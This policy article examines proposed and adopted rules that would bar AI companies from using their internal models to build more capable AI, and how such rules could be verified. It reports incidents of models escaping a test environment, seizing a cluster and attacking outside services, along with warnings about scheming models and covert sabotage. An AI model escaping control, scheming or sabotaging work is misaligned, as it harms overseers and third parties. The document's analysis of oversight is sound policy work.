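# Rules against using internal AI models for AI development, and how they could be verified

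## What it means to permit a model and forbid a use

A rule against using internal AI models for AI development lets a company own and run a model but forbids using it to build more capable AI. It is a kind of end-use restriction, which permits an item but forbids some uses of it. Governments have long applied such restrictions to certain chemicals and machine tools. They became relevant to AI in practice as the leading companies relied on their models for a growing part of their own research.

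### Training, inference and internal deployment

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, together with software that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the company feeds in huge amounts of text and, later, tasks with scored answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or an action. A chatbot's reply comes from inference, and so does the work of an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. An agent writes a piece of code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours.

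Training and inference both use computing power from specialised chips. OpenAI pointed out in September 2026 that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and running a fast agent place different demands on the hardware, though many chips can do either job. The hardware processes a request the same way whatever the answer is for, whether the request is to fix a bug in a hospital's booking system or in a training script.

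*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most frontier models pass through that stage even if the public gets them later, so the term is also useful more broadly for making a model available for use inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

This stage exists partly for testing, since a company has to run a model to find out what it can do and whether it is fit to sell. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the stage usually lasts weeks or months. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly.

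But a new model is also useful to the people who made it. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. Stix and colleagues argued that a company able to automate some of their work would pull further ahead of its competitors, and could then use the lead to automate more. They also thought companies had a reason to keep models secret, because releasing one gives rivals information. They expected that a growing number of the strongest models would only ever be used internally.

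### Capability, computing power and use

Some rules depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its model GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. From then on, OpenAI's researchers had to run Astra in more secure environments, whatever they wanted to use it for.

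Other rules limit computing power. A blunt example is the ban on AI data centres that some US politicians have proposed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects that such a ban would slow AI research and take away computers that people could have used to solve other problems.

An end-use restriction lets a company keep its model and chips but limits what it does with them. For example, the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI.

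Forbidding a use is more precise than forbidding a model, but it is harder to verify. An examiner can test a model for hacking skill, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspecting the model and the data centre alone, however, will not show what the model is being used for.

### How companies use models to build models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides frontier model development into engineering and research. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and the oversight of training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Models now do much of the engineering and play a growing part in the research.

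Code is the clearest case. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines without considering their quality.

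Models also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Real training code has less room for improvement than the test code, so the 52-fold result is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its actual models, but the comparison with a skilled person is fair.

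Developers also use models to monitor and repair training runs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours, Claude isolated the single obscure setting responsible, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review from 2025 cited by Stix and colleagues, lists generating and curating training data among the things developers already used models for, alongside help with chip design.

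The fullest recent figures come from a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and for serving models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

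The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Part of that rise may reflect a move to more expensive models. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which measures activity, not results. Staff OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

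People keep a larger share of the judgment than of any other part of the work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task over the first eight months of 2026 and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

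People in the field call this trend recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do much of the work of building more capable successors, which then do the same. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC that the weaker kind had been going on for years. Anthropic uses the stricter definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, and said in June that it had not reached that point.

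### The case for restricting the use

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP took the letter apart into separate claims and examined each. The argument for an end-use restriction in particular needs slightly different ones:

1. AI models do a large and growing part of the work of AI development.
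2. Because of this, AI capabilities grow faster than they otherwise would.
3. Faster growth leaves less time for safety work and weakens human oversight.
4. Most of what society gains from a finished model comes from its other uses.

If all of these hold, a rule that forbids or delays this one use buys time and leaves most of the benefits alone.

The companies' own figures make the growing share of AI labour hard to dispute, but whether that labour speeds up progress is less settled. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports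 that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one adds models from other companies. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, had seen no speed-up as of August. On balance, a real acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size and how far it extends to messier work are uncertain.

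Faster AI development would be dangerous partly because some defences take a fixed amount of time. If a safeguard against a new kind of cyberattack takes six months to build and test, and capabilities advance at twice the old pace, models will have made a year's worth of progress by the old measure before the safeguard is ready. IFP adds a separate worry that people see less of the research as models do more of it. A recent example is from July 2026, when several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks to repair its controls. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) well enough to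 keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

A company under an end-use restriction could still use its models for other work, such as computer security, and sell them to drug companies and banks. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their June level. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the difficulty has since shifted from finding such flaws to patching them quickly. IFP favours something close to an end-use restriction, in which governments would give companies incentives to move chips and staff towards customers and safety work once automated research crosses a risk threshold.

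Permitting a model but forbidding its use for AI development can still delay some benefits. Diseases that today's models cannot help cure have to wait for better ones, and more people will die if those models are delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved from biology to AI for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development and argues for slowing down only enough to proceed safely.

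### Objections

It is unclear how much time the restriction would gain, because researchers need chips to run their experiments, and faster researchers do not make the chips faster. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose staff work takes up half of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If the staff work four times faster, the project goes 1.6 times faster. Infinitely fast staff would only double its speed.

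How closely real AI research resembles that example is disputed. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The company also held that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disagrees and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of staff work would be enough. METR's later estimate fits better with Redwood's view, though neither is based on a controlled experiment. Proponents of the objection also tend to overlook that a company loses little by giving up models for research if they add little to its pace.

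Restricting one model can also shift work to others. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concluded that computing power placed under new controls will move to other research. This is only indirect evidence about end-use rules, because the change was a security measure, the figures cover a single week, and they concern which models the company trained. Still, a company could respond to a rule that covers only its newest model by doing the same work with the previous one.

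Safety researchers have a different complaint, that they need the same models. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents built on Claude worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Even so, a rule that stopped such work would slow the safety research it was supposed to leave time for. Exempting safety research is the obvious remedy, but someone would then have to distinguish it from other AI research. The exemption itself also calls for caution.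 Stix and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, for AI research or in place of its safety researchers.

Another objection is that rivals may not stop. Anthropic wrote in June that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". One company can pause at once, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front. One reason Amodei gives against stopping is that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Not all the American companies want to slow down, either. In March, Elon Musk said that at his company xAI "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on model improvement, ABC News reported. The risk that rivals continue seems to be the most serious objection for any company acting alone. It is a much weaker objection if all the leading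 developers accept the same rule and each can check that the others keep it.

### The verification problem

Such a check is hard because the same company owns the model, uses it and keeps the records. When a company sells access to a model, the customer has records and interests of their own. Internal use involves no such outsider. The company's staff send the requests, its servers run them, and it decides what to log and for how long. Anthropic noted in June that the inputs to AI training are general-purpose and that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A few thousand requests to a model that the company may lawfully run are even easier to conceal. Even invited outsiders depend on the company for what they can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right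 to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR had the company's cooperation in measuring the pace of research, and an inspector looking for a breach could expect less cooperation.

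## Rules adopted and proposed for internal use

No law in the United States or the European Union yet forbids an AI company to use its own models for AI development. One company has promised to wait two weeks before using each new model this way, and several legislators want to go further. The rules they have put forward take five forms:

- A flat ban forbids the use outright, usually until a government decides to lift the ban.
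- A waiting period forbids it for a fixed time after the company has trained a model.
- A limit on computing power allows AI development but caps the share of the company's computing capacity that can go to it.
- Permission after review means that a regulator must approve a model before the company uses it.
- Disclosure leaves the company free to use the model as it likes, but the company has to report on that use or its risks.

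As of early December 2026, only two of these rules are in effect for internal use. Anthropic has adopted the waiting period as its own policy, and the law in some places requires disclosure. The rest are proposals.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve later ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer.

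The rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it doesn't apply to a smaller and cheaper model. It also restricts only the use of those models for AI development. As the rule is worded, Anthropic can spend the 14 days testing the new model, or use it to look for security flaws or help the sales staff. Its researchers can meanwhile continue AI development with the previous model. OpenAI's experience with Astra, where computing power moved to other models within a week, suggests that they would.

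The terms also leave some questions open. Companies train a model in stages and test unfinished versions. If the 14 days begin only when the last stage ends, a nearly finished version could in principle do AI development before the wait starts. Safety research is also hard to classify, since a technique that makes the next model more honest arguably improves it.

Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and when their training ended. No regulator has the power to check either decision. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with almost as much access as an employee, are the outsiders best placed to check them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has begun working with some, but they have no legal authority to enforce the wait.

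Anthropic could make the promise binding under existing law by writing the wait into its safety framework. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general could then sue Anthropic if it broke the promise, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Amodei has said only that he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

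In the same announcement, Anthropic made a larger delay, moving the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January. It will extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. A release pause is nearly the reverse of an end-use restriction, because it keeps customers from using a model while the company's own researchers can still use it.

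### What a longer wait would add

Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait on the whole industry, of 60 to 90 days according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The wait is part of the fourth of his five principles for federal legislation, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and control of the overall pace at the frontier.

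The length of the wait matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. During a wait of *w* days, researchers using the previous model do as much as they would have done in *w*/*s* days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back about three days and a 90-day wait sets them back 18. If it doubles the speed, the figures are 7 and 45 days. A two-week wait therefore does little to slow research unless each model is a very large improvement on the last.

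Another reason to wait, besides slowing research, is to test whether a new model is trustworthy before letting it work on its successor. That benefit depends on how long good tests take, not on *s*. Nobody knows whether two weeks is enough to test a model that might be hiding its goals.

Competition could also explain the gap between 14 days and 90. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, it could lose most of a lead that Amodei measures in months. Constantin notes that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If a law made every American company wait equally long, none would lose ground to another, but foreign companies could still gain on them.

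Some people who want such a law doubt that Congress will pass it soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that leaving the matter to a federal bill is no longer credible. In *RTFB* (2026), he says full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also said he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress.

### Restricting only the leader

In June 2026, months before Amodei's announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different rule, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would get access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that no single company could build a dangerous lead.

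The second claim is more convincing than the first. Under Howard's rule, the leader's rivals could use the best model in the world to build a better one. Once one of them succeeded, the frontier would move and the restriction would pass to the new leader. The old leader could also keep improving its models with its staff and its second-best model. The rule would probably make the race closer, and might speed it up. It would also require someone to decide which model is best, which is difficult when tests rank models differently.

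Howard said in the same post that he does not want to slow AI down. He prefers to open up self-improvement to as many people as possible. His proposal was a challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown, particularly Anthropic, which he accused of doing the opposite of what safety required. He wrote that Anthropic used its own best model for frontier research and had said that it would "sabotage" others who tried to do the same.

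Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build competing products or to train competing models without its approval. Howard's charge, that a model secretly does the work badly, goes further than a contractual ban. But the terms alone show the asymmetry he objected to, since Anthropic restricts how customers may use Claude in AI development and until November had announced no comparable waiting period for itself.

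### Flat bans

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has planned the broadest of the American bans. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in September 2026. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

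The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and have independent auditors inside every frontier company. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. The logging provision could matter a good deal for an end-use rule, because records of what people asked a model to do are among the few traces of a forbidden use. The criminal penalty would give an engineer a personal reason to refuse a request to switch off logging.

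Khanna's ban applies to models that improve themselves, which is not quite the same as a ban on using models for AI development. If self-improvement means a model building its successor entirely alone, the ban would change little at first, since Anthropic said in June that it had no such model. If the term covers any large contribution to AI development, the ban would stop much of what the leading companies now do every day.

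A package of California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes a bill to temporarily pause development of such technology to Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator. This appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium. Another McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

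The broadest ban is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI. Under Article VIII, countries would prohibit research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, along with some work on AI chips. No government has adopted the draft. The ban would cover the research itself, whether people or AI agents did it, so an inspector who found forbidden research would not have to prove that a model had done it. The treaty would also stop a great deal of human work that the narrower rules allow.

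### California's SB 27

The most detailed proposal aimed at AI development is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, introduced it on 7 December with Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. It would require disclosure, limit computing power, impose a waiting period and give the state further powers to intervene.

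The bill's disclosure provision would require large frontier developers to publish a monthly report on how they divide their computing power. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the report would separate risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify it. Becker has said that the cost of the evaluators is undecided and that the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, without naming them.

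Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill's two main restrictions. A company could devote only a limited share of its computing power to recursive self-improvement, and it would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives AI safety reports, would review both limits every quarter.

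The office would have further powers if it found that AI was accelerating at a pace that threatened security or developers' control of their systems. It could:

- limit research and development on frontier models,
- restrict the use of AI to automate AI research,
- delay the internal deployment of new frontier models, and
- require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risks.

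Before taking any such step, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether the waiting period would apply automatically. Focal News presents it as a standing duty, while Data Governance Signal mentions only the office's power to delay internal deployment. Mowshowitz lists a delay before new models can do AI research as part of the bill and describes broader speed limits as a possibility, which fits the Focal News account better. A standing duty would apply to every new model from the day the law took effect, whereas the office could use a discretionary power only after it had gathered evidence of dangerous acceleration. The companies hold the best evidence of that kind, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrates.

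Under a cap on the share of computing power, a company allowed to devote 40% of its capacity to building more capable systems could double the amount it uses for them by doubling its total capacity. The office would have to keep lowering the cap to hold that amount steady, which may be why the bill provides for quarterly reviews. Unlike a rule about a particular model, the cap also doesn't restrict which models the company uses within its allowance. The company would have every reason to use its best model, since that would get the most research out of each chip. The cap therefore needs the waiting period, or something like it, if the aim is to keep new models out of AI development.

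Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks doing nothing is the greater risk. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps defined as a fraction of computing power. Mowshowitz expects opponents to say that such bills protect the leading companies from competition, but he finds this unpersuasive because the meaningful restrictions fall only on those companies. That seems right for SB 27, since its cap and wait would not apply to smaller rivals outside the top five.

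The bill is at an early stage, as the legislature does not begin its main work until 4 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill two years ago, but Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that he and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, now support new rules. That general support does not commit Becerra to a cap on research.

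### Permission after review

Under a permission rule, a company has to wait for a decision rather than a set date. The clearest example in Congress is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would create a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. It compares the bill with two other federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

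If a company needs a licence only to release a model, it can finish the model, use it for months to build the next one, and then apply. It could also decide never to apply, which Stix and colleagues expected to become more common. To work as an end-use restriction, a permission rule has to require approval before the model is first used internally, or before it is first used in AI development.

Khanna's plan comes closer to this, since it would make self-improvement depend on the agency's approval. Under SB 27, by contrast, a company could deploy a model internally unless the state stepped in, so any delay by the regulator would favour the company. Amodei's first principle is milder still. It would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, but they would need permission only if someone else could reject the assessment.

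Prior approval could be the strictest of these rules or the weakest, depending on the review. A regulator with a small staff may approve whatever it receives, or take so long that the requirement becomes a ban in practice. A fixed waiting period avoids both problems, but it ends on schedule even if the tests have gone badly.

### Laws that require disclosure

Existing laws address internal use mainly as a source of risk. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments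 to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The office receives the summaries in confidence, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The law broadly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. An AI agent that makes a training run 30% more efficient does not cause such an incident, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 while its models do nearly all of its AI development.

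AB 1, a companion to SB 27 that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day, would narrow that gap. It would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right, according to Mowshowitz. It would also lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and add embedded evaluators. Companies would then have to examine and report on the use of models in AI development, but AB 1 would not forbid that use.

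New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have forbidden deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, developing and evaluating models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Even the original version would have done little to restrict AI development, because its exception covered much of the work that an end-use restriction aims at.

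The European Union's AI Act requires more of providers of the most capable models than either state law does. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. But these duties generally apply only if the provider places a model on the European market, and the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. It separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

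It is unclear how these provisions apply to a model used only for AI development. The act's preamble indicates that a model used purely for internal processes may stay outside the rules if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an internal research model meets this test. A regulator could answer that the model helped to build a product that Europeans buy, and was therefore essential to it. If the company is American and runs the model only in American data centres, the regulator's case is even harder to make.

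*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, January 2026) examines how the American and European rules of 2025 deal with models that companies deploy internally. One of the three gaps it identifies is ambiguous scope, which can exempt internal systems from duties that lawmakers meant to apply. Under the European exemptions, for example, a company might keep its strongest model in the research category as long as it doesn't sell the model.

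Another gap is that companies assess compliance at particular moments, while internal systems keep changing. A company may assess a model in January, give it new tools in February and by March have a hundred copies working together on training code. The same model can then do more for AI development than it could when it was assessed. Quarterly summaries under SB 53 only reduce this problem, because much can change in three months when models advance quickly. The monthly reports in SB 27 would be more frequent, but they would cover computing power and would not necessarily reveal a change in tools.

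The last gap is that regulators depend on the developer to tell them that an internal model exists, what it can do and what has gone wrong. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, accuses the company of failing to promptly disclose the July episode in which models broke out of their test environment, as well as related incidents. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or models had gained access to outside networks. Those incidents left victims or technical traces outside the ordinary course of work. But if a researcher asks a new model to improve some training code on day 10 of a 14-day wait, there is no victim, and the company may have the only record of the request.

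## What counts as using a model for AI development

Almost any definition of AI development would cover a request to improve training code. Much of the other work at an AI company is harder to classify, because the same code and engineers often serve both today's customers and the next model. A rule therefore has to specify what kind of link to the next model counts. The rule could be based on the user's purpose, the type of task, the effect on later models, or the team or system where the work happens.

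### Four possible tests

Under a purpose test, a company breaks the rule if the person making a request intends the result to help make future models more capable. A judge would look for evidence of that intention in project plans, messages and testimony, as courts do in many other disputes. The test closely matches the reason for the rule, but it covers failed attempts and misses uses that help the next model by accident. Drafters would also have to decide whether AI development must be the only purpose of a request, the main one or one of several.

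When an agent delegates work, the purpose that matters is that of the person who set up the project, even if that person never sees the agent's instructions. For example, an agent may divide a large project among dozens of copies of the same model and tell one copy only to make a certain function faster.

A task test relies on a list of activities, which might include changing training code, running training experiments and producing training data. An inspector would compare the model's work with the list and would not need to find out why anyone wanted the work done. The test would wrongly cover a billing team that trains a tiny model to spot fraud, since the tasks are the same, and it would miss any task the drafters left out. A person could also break a listed task into unlisted pieces, because a training program consists largely of file handling, arithmetic and communication between machines.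 A list would also become outdated. One written in 2020 would probably not have mentioned building practice environments for agents, which is now a common part of training.

Under an effect test, the company breaks the rule if the restricted model's work makes a later model more capable than it would otherwise have been. The inspector can apply this test only after the later model has been trained, and has to estimate how capable it would have been without that work. Unless the test has a threshold, it covers almost everything, including better payroll software that saves a researcher an hour, but a threshold would miss small contributions that add up. If each of 1,000 changes makes training 0.1% more efficient, no single change is noticeable, but together they make it about 2.7 times as efficient (1.001 to the power of 1,000).

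The last test depends on who uses the model and where. The company breaks the rule if anyone in a unit that builds models uses the restricted model, or if that model has access to the systems where training takes place. An inspector can check staff lists, accounts and permissions without interpreting any requests. The test wrongly covers a researcher who asks the model to translate a letter, and it misses a product engineer who uses the model to write code that the training staff later adopt. A company could also evade the rule by moving its researchers into a "product quality" department, so the law would have to define the unit by the work it does. Even so, classifying a few departments is much easier than classifying millions of requests.

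### Hard cases

The tests give different results even when each is defined fairly precisely. In the comparison below, the purpose test depends on the user's main purpose. The task list covers training code, training experiments, training data and capability tests. The effect test covers work that makes a later model noticeably more capable, or noticeably cheaper or quicker to train. The team test covers staff who build models and the systems used to train them. In the last row only, the rule applies to customers as well as the company.

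| Use of the restricted model | User's purpose | Type of task | Effect on later models | Team or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service engineer speeds up a data loader that training also uses | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the next training run gains noticeably | Allowed |
| Safety research that also improves capability | Allowed if safety is the main aim | Forbidden if it involves training | Forbidden if later models gain | Depends on whether safety staff count as model builders |
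| Making inference cheaper for customers | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it also makes training cheaper | Allowed if a product team does it |
| Generating training data for the next model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the data help | Forbidden |
| Designing evaluations | Depends on what they are for | Forbidden | Forbidden if developers train models on them | Depends on the team |
| Summarising papers for a researcher who works on capability | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless someone can trace a gain | Forbidden |
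| An agent rewrites its own tools during a customer-support job | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless later models inherit the tools | Allowed |
| A customer does AI research through the product | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the customer's model gains | Allowed |

Generating training data is the only use that all four tests would normally forbid.

A data loader is a program that reads stored data and passes it to the chips in batches. If it is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Suppose the chips spend 10% of a training run waiting for data. A loader twice as fast halves the wait and shortens the run by 5%, even though the engineer who sped it up only wanted customers' messages to load sooner.

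Cheaper inference helps a company train models as well as serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Producing those attempts is inference, so a company that makes inference cheaper can afford more training. It can also afford to run more research agents.

Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, have a similar double use. Safety staff need them to decide whether a model is fit to release. If a computer can score a test automatically, developers can also use it to train a model by rewarding the model for passing. An inspector cannot tell from reading the test which use the company intends.

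Forbidding models from summarizing papers seems too strict, since search engines offer similar help. But an exemption for summaries would cover more kinds of help as models improve. If a summary ends by recommending which experiment to run next, the model has made a research decision.

The agent in the table rewrites the scripts and instructions it uses, but not the model's weights. This may make it much better at its job, and some people would call that self-improvement. The next model benefits only if staff give it the same tools or train it on the agent's work.

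A rule on internal use would normally not cover use by customers. A company could therefore get around it by giving a contractor or subsidiary early access to a model and having that party do the AI research and hand back the results. Drafters could close most of this loophole by treating work done on the company's behalf as internal use.

For an inspector, the team test is the best starting point because it depends on facts that a company finds hard to dispute. It mainly misses useful work by other teams. A short list of tasks that nobody in the company may give the model would cover the most important of that work, and a purpose test could serve as a backup against deliberate evasion. The effect test mainly helps the people who write the rule decide which teams and tasks to name.

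### An innocent request with a later use

Suppose a company is on day 5 of a 14-day wait. An engineer who maintains its customer-support system asks the new model to write a program that finds near-identical complaints, so that staff can answer them together. The engineer adds the program to the company's shared code. Four months later, a colleague who prepares training data for the model's successor finds the program and uses it to remove near-identical documents from the data. Models generally learn better from text with fewer duplicates, so the successor is slightly more capable as a result.

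The engineer's request did not breach the rule under the purpose test, and the colleague's later actions don't change what the engineer intended. It was also not a breach under the task test, because sorting complaints is not on the list, or under the team test, because the engineer works in customer support.

The colleague is clearly doing AI development, but is only copying a file, not running the new model. A rule against using the model would not cover this, though a rule against using its outputs might. By then, however, the wait has been over for more than three months, so the colleague could lawfully have asked the model to write the same program from scratch.

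There is a breach only under the effect test, and only if the successor turns out better. The engineer would then have broken the rule on day 5 without being able to know it. This is unfair, and it is useless to an inspector who has to decide during the wait whether the company is complying.

Under most versions of the rule, then, no breach ever occurs. That seems right for a waiting period, because the wait is meant to keep the new model's help out of AI development for 14 days and the help arrived on about day 125.

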